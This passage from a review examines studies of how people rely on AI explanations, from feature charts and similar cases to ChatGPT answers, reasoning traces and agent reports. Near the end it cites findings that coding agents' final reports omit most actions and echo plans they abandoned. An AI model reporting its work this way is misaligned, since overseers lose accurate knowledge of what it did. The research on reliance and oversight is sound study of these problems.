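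Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to concentrate on the trends, partly because the study was small. The comparison with unaided decisions also has a problem that more participants would not solve. People first decided without the AI, did not have to speak and were seeing the cases for the first time. In the next phase, they had the AI, thought aloud and saw the same cases again. Speaking may have made them more careful, and the second look may have helped them. This objection is an interpretation of the design, and the researchers do not raise it beyond a general warning about engagement.

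The study also had no condition in which people saw the AI's answer without an explanation. An incorrect answer can mislead people by itself, so the drop from 41% to 18% on the AI's errors in the income task does not show that the feature weights caused the overreliance.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation does not have these problems. With both, people spoke aloud and were seeing the cases for the second time, and the order was random. But the paper's significance tests for accuracy all compare an explanation with the silent phase. In a rough calculation that combines the two tasks and treats all decisions as independent, chance alone would produce an overall difference this large between the explanations about 6% of the time. For the cases where the AI was wrong, the figure is about 0.2%. Speaking may still have helped people more with one kind of explanation than with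 the other. The similar cases also came with true answers, so they taught people something about incomes and professions as well as about the AI.

The unusually high share of AI errors matters even more for how to read the results. Suppose people had responded to right and wrong answers just as they did in the study, but the AI had made errors only at its usual rate. Overall accuracy would then have been roughly as follows:

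| | AI alone | People alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81% | 67% | 73% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 63% | 73% | 76% |

If the AI had usually been right, people shown similar cases would have done about as well as the AI alone, so the complementary performance would have almost disappeared. People shown feature weights, which seemed to make little difference in the study, would have made clearly better decisions than people working alone, because following the AI more often helps when it is usually right. The choice of cases was sensible for studying overreliance, but the overall accuracies are weak evidence of how much either explanation would help in ordinary use.

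The participants were also unusually experienced with machine learning. Nineteen of the 26 had used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts, and only one had no experience of them. That person described the AI as "more of a person or a friend". The researchers found no significant effect of background, but with so few participants they could have detected only a very large one.

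They also suggest that similar cases should especially help people who know little about the task. Their evidence is that the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%. But the whole group improved by about 11 percentage points, so these five gained no more than the others. People selected for a low score also tend to do better the next time without any help.

### Testing the routes without thinking aloud

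Researchers have since tested parts of this account on larger groups who did not have to think aloud, but nobody appears to have tested all three routes together.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and then decided again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time. Those who had taken longer over their first decision were less likely to switch. This fits both the idea that a firm view of the outcome protects people from the AI's errors and the researchers' own suggestion that people become attached to an answer they have worked on, whether or not it is right.

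When people had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched 34% of the time overall. Those who had experience with AI and saw a bar chart of feature weights switched 59% of the time. That is close to the 8 of 14 in the income task, although with so few decisions the match could be luck. The result suggests that people defer to feature weights even when they aren't asked to think aloud. It is weaker evidence that the charts cause this, because the people who saw bar charts took part in a later round than those who saw no explanation, and used a different AI.

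The same experiment gives reason to doubt that people would often argue with an explanation in ordinary use. In one case where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of them missed it. People can't object to feature weights they haven't read, and they may read more of an explanation when they are thinking aloud, so the transcripts may overstate how often people argue with one.

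Whether people can use their knowledge of features also depends on the examples they see. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared the nearest neighbours with neighbours that better represented their class. With the more representative neighbours, people rated the AI's errors as less correct (2.49 compared with 2.83), rated its right answers about the same, and took less time. These were only ratings, though, and people may doubt an answer without overruling it.

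*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether knowing an AI's limits helps people decide when to overrule it. In the study, 272 people did a similar income task, with a threshold of $80,000 and an AI that was right 80% of the time. For each case, one group saw the percentage of similar individuals the AI was right about, which is much the same information as its record on two neighbours. That group scored 81.5%, compared with 78.0% for people who had no AI and 79.0% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

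The researchers chose the AI's errors so that this percentage was low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, the group was less likely to follow an error when the percentage was low and more likely to follow one when it was high. People evidently use such a signal, so false reassurance can mislead them. The same danger existed in the think-aloud study, where the AI had been right about both similar cases in 33 of its 78 errors. Participants caught only nine of those 33.

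If similar cases help people because they show the AI's mistakes, hiding the true answers should remove much of the benefit. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did not set out to test this, but their design comes close. They modelled their example-based explanations on the earlier study and again used an AI that was right on 62.5% of the cases, this time for loan applications. They divided 288 participants into six groups, one of which saw the AI's predictions for three similar applicants but not the true outcomes. The similar cases did not clearly improve accuracy. This is consistent with the true outcomes being important, but everyone with AI help also saw how confident the AI was, which gave them another sign that it might be wrong.

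Chen and colleagues explain an older conflicting result in a similar way. In a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, example-based explanations did no better than feature-based ones, but the examples included only cases that the AI had got right. Researchers could test this account directly by showing everyone the same two neighbours but hiding the true answers from half the participants.

The closest attempt to repeat the whole study used language models in place of people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) rebuilt the income task and gave it to 14 models under three conditions: alone, with the AI's answer and feature weights, and with the AI's answer and two similar cases. For people, similar cases had ranked first, no AI second and feature weights last. All 14 models' results correlated positively with this order, but only four models reproduced it exactly.

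That order is a doubtful standard, because the human scores for second and third place differ by half a percentage point. Nine models had a correlation of 0.5. They may have swapped those two places, which would hardly matter, or done better alone than with similar cases, which would contradict the main finding. In the biography task, the models did so well alone that the AI had little room to help them. Kenny and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not show that it reached its answer as a person would. Their results may help show whether similar cases contain useful information, but they can't show which route a person takes when overruling an AI.

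## Predicting a wine classifier: from spoken strategies to a model of the user

Language models are one way to simulate the people who read AI explanations. An older way is to listen to people think aloud and write a program that does the task as they describe it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did this around 1960. Wurgaft and colleagues recount that think-aloud data helped shape Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human reasoning.

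Louth Bin Rawshan, Zhuoyu Wang and Brian Lim of the National University of Singapore applied the idea to AI explanations in *CoAX*. They listened to 20 undergraduates predicting an AI's answers, turned the students' strategies into programs, and compared the programs with the decisions of 335 other people.

### Twenty students and five measurements

The published quotations come from a forward simulation task, in which the students had to predict a small neural network's answers. The network classified wines as low or high quality from their vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol, and was right about 79% of the time.

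Students worked with two of three versions of the task, judging ten wines in each. One version gave no explanation. Another gave importance scores, which showed how strongly each measurement supported the AI's answer without revealing that answer. Measurements that counted against the answer scored zero. The third version showed signed attributions as bars, with one colour for Type 1 and another for Type 2. For each wine, students first predicted the AI's answer without an explanation, then predicted it again with the explanation if they had one, and finally saw the answer.

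Two of the researchers grouped the remarks into strategies by open, axial and selective coding. When students saw no explanation, they chose a few measurements that seemed to matter and used them for every wine. One student relied on vinegar taint and said, "I'm ignoring the rest." Another dismissed pH after seeing one low-quality wine with a low pH. This strategy fails when a measurement that seldom matters determines the prediction for an unusual wine.

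Importance scores led to three different strategies:

- Some students looked at the measurements with the highest scores for the current wine and recalled earlier wines with similar values. This depends on finding a good match among a few remembered wines, and a measurement they left out may have made the difference.
- Some gave each score a direction from memory, such as high sulphates pointing to Type 2, and added up the two sides. If they remember a direction wrongly, the score moves from one side to the other and shifts the balance by twice its size.
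- Some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the measurements. One student predicted Type 1 "if Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol". But alcohol can be important because it is high or because it is low, and the score doesn't show which.

All the students who saw signed attributions added up the bars, at least roughly. They mostly looked at the longest bars and considered the short ones when the result was close. One student compared only the amount of each colour and chose Type 1 because there was more blue. Another chose Type 1 because of a large red bar. In the tutorial for the later online study, red meant Type 1, so the student who relied on blue may have misread the colours, unless the researchers' note on the quotation is wrong.

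Adding the bars is a sensible strategy, but it requires no knowledge of how the AI classifies wine. LIME produced the bars by fitting a simple formula to the AI's predictions, and each bar is one term in that formula. A student who can add them will usually get the answer without looking at the wine. Researchers have to remove the bars to find out what people have learned about the AI.

### From a remark to a program

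The strategies that rely on remembered wines share a theory called instance-based learning, according to which people decide by recalling similar past cases. CoAX, the resulting model, gives each remembered case a similarity S to the new one:

S = exp(−αd + A), where A = −λ ln(Δt)

Here d is the distance between the two cases on the measurements a person attends to, and α sets how sharply similarity falls with distance. A is the memory's activation, which fades at a rate λ with the time Δt since the person saw the case. If A falls below a threshold, the program treats the case as forgotten. The probability of a label is its share of the total similarity.

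Suppose α = 1, λ = 0.5, and a person remembers two wines. The Type 1 wine is at a distance of 0.5 and came up one step ago. The Type 2 wine is closer, at 0.2, but came up four steps ago.

| | Activation A | Similarity S |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 wine | −0.5 × ln 1 = 0 | exp(−0.5) = 0.607 |
| Type 2 wine | −0.5 × ln 4 = −0.693 | exp(−0.2 − 0.693) = 0.409 |

The probability of Type 1 is 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.409) = 0.60, so the more recent wine has more weight even though it is less similar. With α above about 2.3, the more similar wine would have more weight. The values of α that best matched people's decisions averaged between 24 and 31, depending on the strategy, and at 24 the more similar wine gets more than 99% of the weight. The researchers report standard deviations of 32 to 35 for these values, which is impossible if they searched only between 1 and 40, as they also report.

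Each strategy is a variation on this calculation. For students who relied on a few fixed measurements, the program computes d from only the measurements that best separate the remembered wines of the two types. For students who followed the highest importance scores, it chooses the measurements separately for each wine. For those who looked only at patterns in the scores, it compares scores instead of measurements.

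The adding strategy needs a different formula. The program recalls whether similar values of each measurement went with Type 1 or Type 2, gives the importance score a plus or minus sign accordingly, and adds the scores up:

P(Type 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ζ × total))

The parameter ζ sets how strongly the total affects the choice. If alcohol scores 0.5 towards Type 1, and sulphates and pH score 0.2 and 0.1 towards Type 2, the total is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. With ζ = 2.8, close to the average in the study, the probability of choosing Type 1 is 0.64. When the bars already have signs, the program adds their values. The last program models people who weren't trying by guessing.

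These programs contain details that no student mentioned, such as how quickly memories fade. If a program fails, the cause may be one of these added details rather than the strategy.

### What the online participants did

The 335 online participants each saw one version of the explanations, with cases about either wines, people's incomes or types of forest. They had two sessions, each with ten training cases followed by 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without. Another 165 people failed the comprehension questions and could not take part, so the sample probably lacks many of the people most likely to misread a chart.

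This table shows how often participants predicted the AI's answer correctly.

| | Wine | Income | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions on screen | 84% | 86% | 95% |
| Importance scores on screen | 65% | 80% | 62% |
| Trained with attributions, tested without | 67% | 80% | 57% |
| Trained with importance scores, tested without | 69% | 74% | 59% |
| No explanation at any time | 61% | 68% | 58% |

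Signed attributions helped people a great deal while they were visible, especially for forests, but people learned little from them that lasted. The researchers write that people trained with either explanation later did significantly better without it than people who had never seen one. In their tables, this holds for only one of the six comparisons, the one for importance scores and wine.

The researchers inferred how people had decided by fitting the programs to each set of 18 choices and keeping the one that fit best. When importance scores were on screen, adding them up was the best match in 37–39% of sessions, depending on the cases. Relying on fixed measurements, which ignores the explanation, was the best match in 22–35%, following the highest scores in 18–37%, and looking only at patterns in the scores in 3–7%. Guessing was the best match for 14.2% of participants.

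People classed as adding up the scores were the most accurate, and significantly more so than people classed as using fixed measurements in all three sets of cases. This result is partly circular, because adding tends to produce the AI's answer, so someone who often gives that answer for any reason is likely to be classed as adding.

### Why silent decisions are a stronger test

More sessions with students would show whether others describe the same strategies, but they would be weaker evidence of how people decide than testing a program that applies those strategies. A student can talk about adding up the bars and then go by the longest one. A program predicts a definite choice for every wine, which can be checked against the choices people make. Suppose a wine has one blue bar of length 5 and two red bars of length 2 each. Adding the lengths gives blue, while counting the bars gives red.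 If people keep choosing red for such wines, they are not adding, even if many students say they are.

Testing the program on people who work in silence also helps check for reactivity. The students may have reasoned in an orderly way because someone was listening. If their strategies predict the choices of other people working alone, speaking is unlikely to have produced those strategies.

A second study by the same team, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), contains a simple prediction of this kind. In it, 24 students thought aloud while using either a list of weights or a decision tree, in which the reader compares values with a series of thresholds to reach an answer. Unlike the bars in *CoAX*, the weights and the tree stayed the same for every case. When the tree was hidden, some students misremembered it. One compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

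Among 340 online participants, hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wine. People who used weights did not do significantly worse without them. The students' remarks gave a reason to expect the drop without the tree, but did not clearly give one to expect the result for weights, since one student had also forgotten nearly all the weights.

### Why a good fit does not prove the strategy

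CoAX's match with silent decisions is less convincing than it first appears. The researchers compared CoAX with three machine-learning programs: a decision tree, a small neural network and a program that looks up the most similar cases. The first two rows below convert their figures into the typical probability that each program gave to the person's choice. The other rows show the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a program for each adjustable parameter. Lower BIC values are better.

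| | No explanation | Importance scores | Signed attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, CoAX | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Probability, best machine-learning program | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| BIC, CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| BIC, best machine-learning program | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| BIC, guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

CoAX does best on probability in every column. On BIC, it is barely ahead in the first two columns and well behind the neural network in the third, although the paper prints CoAX's figure there in bold as the best. The last row is not in the paper but can be calculated from the BIC formula. Guessing has no parameters, so its BIC for 18 choices is 2 × 18 × ln 2 = 25.0, which is lower, and therefore better, than CoAX's in every column. CoAX's scores also conflict with the researchers' stated procedure, which was to keep the program with the lowest BIC for each session. Guessing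 was one of the options, so no session should have scored above 25.0.

The researchers also report that the average accuracy of simulated and real groups rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.988. Accuracy levels can still differ when the correlation is this high, and on the income cases the simulated users scored 3 to 8 percentage points below the real ones in every condition.

The researchers tuned CoAX on the same choices they used to measure its fit. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the danger of this with a model that has one parameter for every choice, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. They recommend testing a model on choices that were not used to fit it. Since everyone in the online study did two sessions, the researchers could have fitted the model to each person's first session and used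 it to predict the second.

Wilson and Collins also advise against comparing a model only with weak alternatives. None of the three machine-learning programs was given the information that bars can be added, and each learned from ten cases. Programs that count the bars or follow the longest one would have been stronger comparisons, because they use the same chart in a different way.

A model that predicts new choices well may still describe the wrong strategy, because different strategies often lead to the same answer. In the gambling study by Xie and colleagues, what people said often suggested a different kind of program than their choices alone did. Researchers can test whether their method tells strategies apart by simulating people who use a known strategy and seeing whether the method identifies it. *CoAX* reports no such test, and 18 choices may be too few for the method to pass.

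The speakers and the silent participants were also different people, so the study can't show whether anyone's own report was true. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by asking people to make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had mattered. They also checked their fitting method on simulated people.

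The reported weights agreed well with the weights that best explained each person's choices, with average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across three studies. Between 35% and 47% of people also correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with one in six by chance. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate, so the choosers probably knew something that their choices did not reveal. These results support verbal reports more than the stocking experiment does. But the researchers had told people beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and judging which home they liked is a different task from predicting an AI. CoAX could have made a similar comparison by asking its online participants at the end how they had decided.

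### Experiments on simulated users

The researchers then used CoAX to simulate 100 users per condition in experiments that would be expensive to run with people. More training cases helped users who predicted without an explanation, up to a point, while users with signed attributions did well from the start. Showing more measurements improved predictions made with signed attributions but worsened those made without an explanation. Of four methods for calculating the scores, Input Gradients helped least.

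The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on people. Some largely reflect how the user model works. It receives each bar as an exact number, so it can't misjudge a length, confuse two colours or mistake a feature's weight for its amount, as the loan officer did. But real users might well get lost in a chart with nine bars. The simulations are more useful for narrowing down which designs to test than for choosing between them.

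### Trying out explanations of emotion in a voice

Researchers can also learn from think-aloud sessions without building a model, by using them to find problems before a larger experiment. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, did this with an AI that recognised eight emotions in recordings of actors saying sentences such as "dogs are sitting by the door". They tried three kinds of explanation:

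- a coloured bar marking the moments that mattered most to the AI;
- clips of the same actor saying the same words with other emotions;
- a comparison of the recording with those clips on six cues, such as loudness and shrillness.

Fourteen people each judged three recordings on an audio call. They named the emotion, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. The answer usually came with one or more of the explanations. One participant thought the coloured bar showed the rise and fall of the voice. Many found the comparison clips intuitive, but one called the cues "too abstract to use for comparison". Some listened for a rising tone, as in a question, to recognise surprise. The six cues did not include changes in tone, so a questionnaire about them would probably have missed this strategy.

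In the experiment that followed, 161 people named emotions with different explanations or none. Only the clips and cues together clearly improved their judgements. The coloured bar did not help, which fits the confusion in the think-aloud sessions. Combining all three explanations did not help either, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than no explanation. People had found the cues abstract, but a designer who dropped them for that reason would have lost the only version that clearly worked.

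For both studies, Zhang and Lim chose only recordings that the AI had judged correctly and that came with coherent explanations. This suited their aim of studying how people use explanations, but it meant that participants who followed the AI were always right. When one participant said that low shrillness was "consistent with my understanding" of sadness, she may have been checking the AI or just agreeing with it. A recording that the AI had misjudged could have shown which she was doing.

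The experiment could not show this either, because Zhang and Lim hid the AI's answer while participants judged the recordings. In a pilot study, people had copied the answer instead of studying the explanation.

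## Checking a chatbot's answers: from think-aloud observations to an experiment

Zhang and Lim used think-aloud sessions to find faults in their explanations before running an experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used them to decide what their experiment should test. They watched 16 people check ChatGPT's answers, identified the features that seemed to sway them, and then varied those features for 308 other people.

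### Reasons for an answer

The bars in a feature chart come from measuring the model, whereas a chatbot explains an answer by writing more text. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for any supporting detail in that text, such as population figures or the steps of a calculation. These details give reasons why the answer is correct, but the model may not have reached the answer that way. For example, to get explanations for wrong answers for their study, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it gave fluent reasons.

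Many newer models also produce a reasoning trace, a long passage of step-by-step text before the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and advises researchers to test for faithfulness instead of assuming it.

Nine of Kim and colleagues' 16 participants took ChatGPT's replies as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when the replies cited sources or went step by step. Four others rejected the idea, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". The researchers write that the belief was most common among people who knew little about language models, but their list of participants shows very little difference. Five of the eight people with less knowledge held the belief, as did four of the eight with more.

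### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

The sessions took place on video calls in June 2024. Each participant got a general question, a health or legal question and a maths problem, and had to answer each correctly using ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. They then did the same three tasks again with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again".

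In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, wrong in 13, and contained no answer in one. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the 34 tasks where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. People who followed a wrong answer were about as confident (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as people who followed a right one (5.97).

After the follow-up prompts, participants changed their answer in only three of 47 tasks, each time from wrong to right. In two of those three, ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Yet participants' confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself or because they had more information.

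From the recordings and interviews, Kim and colleagues identified three features that people used to judge an answer, one of which was the explanation itself. A participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT could provide, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

The next was inconsistency. One participant read in ChatGPT's output that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted them twice. (The 2024 Paris Games had not yet begun.) Another participant had to say whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. The output gave the car's date as 2008 and later as 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking one fact at a time, and got the right answer.

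People also looked for sources. In one maths problem, they had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources and corrected it. Across both rounds, people who checked sources for a wrong answer reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times.

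These observations could not show whether explanations make people rely on an answer more, because ChatGPT explained every answer, leaving no unexplained answers for comparison. The effect of sources is also hard to separate from the kind of person who asked for them, since ChatGPT seldom gave sources unless asked, and a careful person may be more likely both to ask and to catch an error. The number of tasks with sources rose from 17 to 30 in the second round, but the researchers' list suggested asking for them in that round, so the rise is weak evidence of what people would look for unprompted.

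### A chatbot called Theta

The experiment removed these choices. Kim and colleagues registered its design and analysis in advance. They chose 12 yes-or-no or either-or questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant answered eight of them with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta, which gave one fixed reply per question. The reply came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

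| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Had a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the experiment used questions that most people get wrong.

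An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points. In the researchers' model, it multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.8. Without sources, agreement with wrong answers rose by only 4.6 points, or 14 people, which could be due to chance. When replies with and without sources are combined, agreement with wrong answers rises from 73% to 80%, which is stronger evidence of overreliance. In a rough calculation that treats all answers as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Explanations also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask anything further.

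Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. With an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points.

Which display is best depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people answered correctly most often with sources alone (52.6%), slightly more than with both sources and an explanation (51.5%). If they had responded the same way to a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, they would have scored about 74% with both, 72% with an explanation alone and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone protect people best from the chatbot's errors, but they lead to the most correct answers overall only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time.

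### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained inconsistencies. For instance, the answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation listed populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with these wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

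This fits what people said in the think-aloud study, but it is weaker evidence than the results on sources. The researchers used the inconsistencies ChatGPT happened to produce instead of assigning them to questions at random. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. A fairer test would show some people a consistent explanation of a wrong answer and others an inconsistent explanation of the same answer.

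All three explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. One said that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. A reader could use the figures without treating the contradiction as a sign that Theta was unreliable. The Tesla case was different, because a reader couldn't tell from two conflicting dates which was correct. Kim and colleagues also write that people relied less on inconsistent explanations than on answers with no explanation, but that difference (69.7% against about 73%) could easily be chance.

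### Which spoken claims held up

Explanations did raise reliance, as described by the participant who relied more on ChatGPT when it explained more. In the think-aloud study, this could have seemed a sensible way to judge an answer. Only the comparison with unexplained answers showed that it also led people to accept errors.

The experiment also supported the claim that sources help people catch mistakes, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. They chose whether to click, so some of that gap may come from more careful people clicking more. Most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still answered incorrectly, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

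The experiment left other claims untested. Theta gave only one reply, so participants could not catch it changing its answer or question it for three more rounds, as the person with the Tesla question did. They could write a follow-up question but never saw a reply to it. The experiment also did not test whether people rely more on a chatbot if they believe its explanation describes how it works.

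Without the think-aloud study, the researchers might not have examined inconsistencies. The experiment also recorded people's reasons, though in less detail, in a questionnaire at the end. There, 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its sources conflicted with its answer, and another 29 wrote that they had done so when there were no sources. But overall, participants agreed with wrong answers more often when sources were missing, so the lack of sources can't have made them much more cautious.

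People also opened sources far more often in the think-aloud study, in 30 of the 47 tasks where ChatGPT gave them (63.8%), than in the experiment (25.8%). Kim and colleagues mention this as a sign that thinking aloud may have changed behaviour. It probably did to some extent, but the think-aloud participants were also on a video call with a researcher, and most had asked for the sources they opened.

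People can check an AI's answers often even when they aren't thinking aloud. In the online experiment that followed the think-aloud sessions in *Show me the evidence*, 64% of 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The documents were on the same page as the AI's verdict, so checking took one click and didn't require visiting another site. Written explanations reduced the share of participants who opened everything from 83% to 55–57%, but did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts. The harm explanations cause may therefore depend on how easy they are to check. But participants could also choose "Do more research" instead of committing to an answer, which made it easier to be cautious.

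### Longer and more persuasive explanations

Kim and colleagues compared having an explanation with having none, but they did not test whether people rely more on a chatbot when it explains more. Two experiments from May 2026 come closer to testing that.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. A chatbot answered five of the ten correctly. It showed either its answer alone, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full reasoning trace with the answer behind a button.

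| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Both the summary and the full trace raised trust, but neither improved scores. The full trace raised trust no more than the summary did, although the participant in Kim and colleagues' study had expected more text to increase their own trust. Trust ratings don't measure reliance, and the experiment did not measure how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers.

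The lower scores with the full trace are hard to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They picked problems on which both models did equally well, but the models' writing may still differ. This group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer doesn't have these problems, because GPT-5 produced both.

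Participants also described afterwards how they had used the chatbot. Of those who saw full traces, 35% said they had mainly taken its answers, and 21% said they had worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. Among those who saw summaries, the figures were 28% and 29%. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that full traces may encourage people to delegate, but the gap between 35% and 28% could be chance. Participants described all ten problems at once, so their reports can't show what they did when a trace looked wrong. Someone who felt "guided" may have followed every step or only glanced at the last line.

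In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, with no explanation or with one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

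The researchers expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but only the neutral explanation clearly increased it compared with showing the prediction alone. Accuracy did not change, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive texts made people take longer to decide. Perhaps the exaggerated language made readers suspicious, or they were trying to find the argument in it. A few think-aloud sessions could have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

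If one-sided explanations mislead people, chatbots could argue both for and against their own answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried this with difficult science and maths problems. This table shows how often people judged the AI's answers to be correct.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
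| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw both sides argued. But each group had only 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so the seven-point drop could well be chance. The paper also concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Its figures don't support this, because people accepted wrong answers at practically the same rate with a trace as without one.

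### People reading traces and agents' reports

Kim and colleagues first listened to people read short explanations and then tested what they said. No study appears to have done this for reasoning traces yet, but observations it could build on are accumulating. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) collected people's accounts of how they look for errors in traces. Some began with the model's plan and others with key assumptions or results, and one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Many found the traces too long. Several checked steps by searching the web or drawing on their own knowledge, much as the ChatGPT users had turned to sources. Cutting a trace into short, self-contained steps might make checking easier. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reports that people rated such a format as more useful and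 easier to use, but these ratings don't measure whether people find more errors.

Who people think wrote an explanation may matter as much as its length. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought aloud while comparing AI-written and human-written explanations of electrical engineering, first without labels and later with both true and swapped labels. The swapped labels let researchers hear what students say about AI-written text when they believe a person wrote it.

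Reports by AI agents are harder to check, because an agent may take hundreds of actions and then describe them in a few paragraphs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done and judged its work by how good the plan seemed. In the 5,851 real coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Overall, the reports were no closer to the plan than to the work, but the further the work departed from the plan, the closer the reports were to the plan relative to the work. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be reassured by their similarity when the agent has departed from the plan.

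Studies of how people read such reports mostly ask for explanations afterwards. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants answer what the paper calls a think-aloud prompt after each task, explaining what the agent did and why, so their answers are retrospective reports and partly a test of understanding. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines developers' explanations after a task with screen recordings, and counts asking an agent to run a test separately from running one. This distinction would also be useful in a think-aloud study, because a developer who says "okay, it's tested" may mean either.

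Such a study would also need the agent's full log, because a developer reading a report aloud can comment only on the actions it mentions. Researchers could not tell from the transcript alone what the report had left out.

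## Oncologists reading a cancer relapse prediction

An oncologist who reads that a patient's lung cancer has a 61% chance of coming back can't look up whether it will, and may not find out for years. She has to judge the prediction from what the system shows her and what she knows about such patients. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, recorded ten oncologists at one Spanish hospital as they judged such predictions for the first time.

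### Two patients and a score

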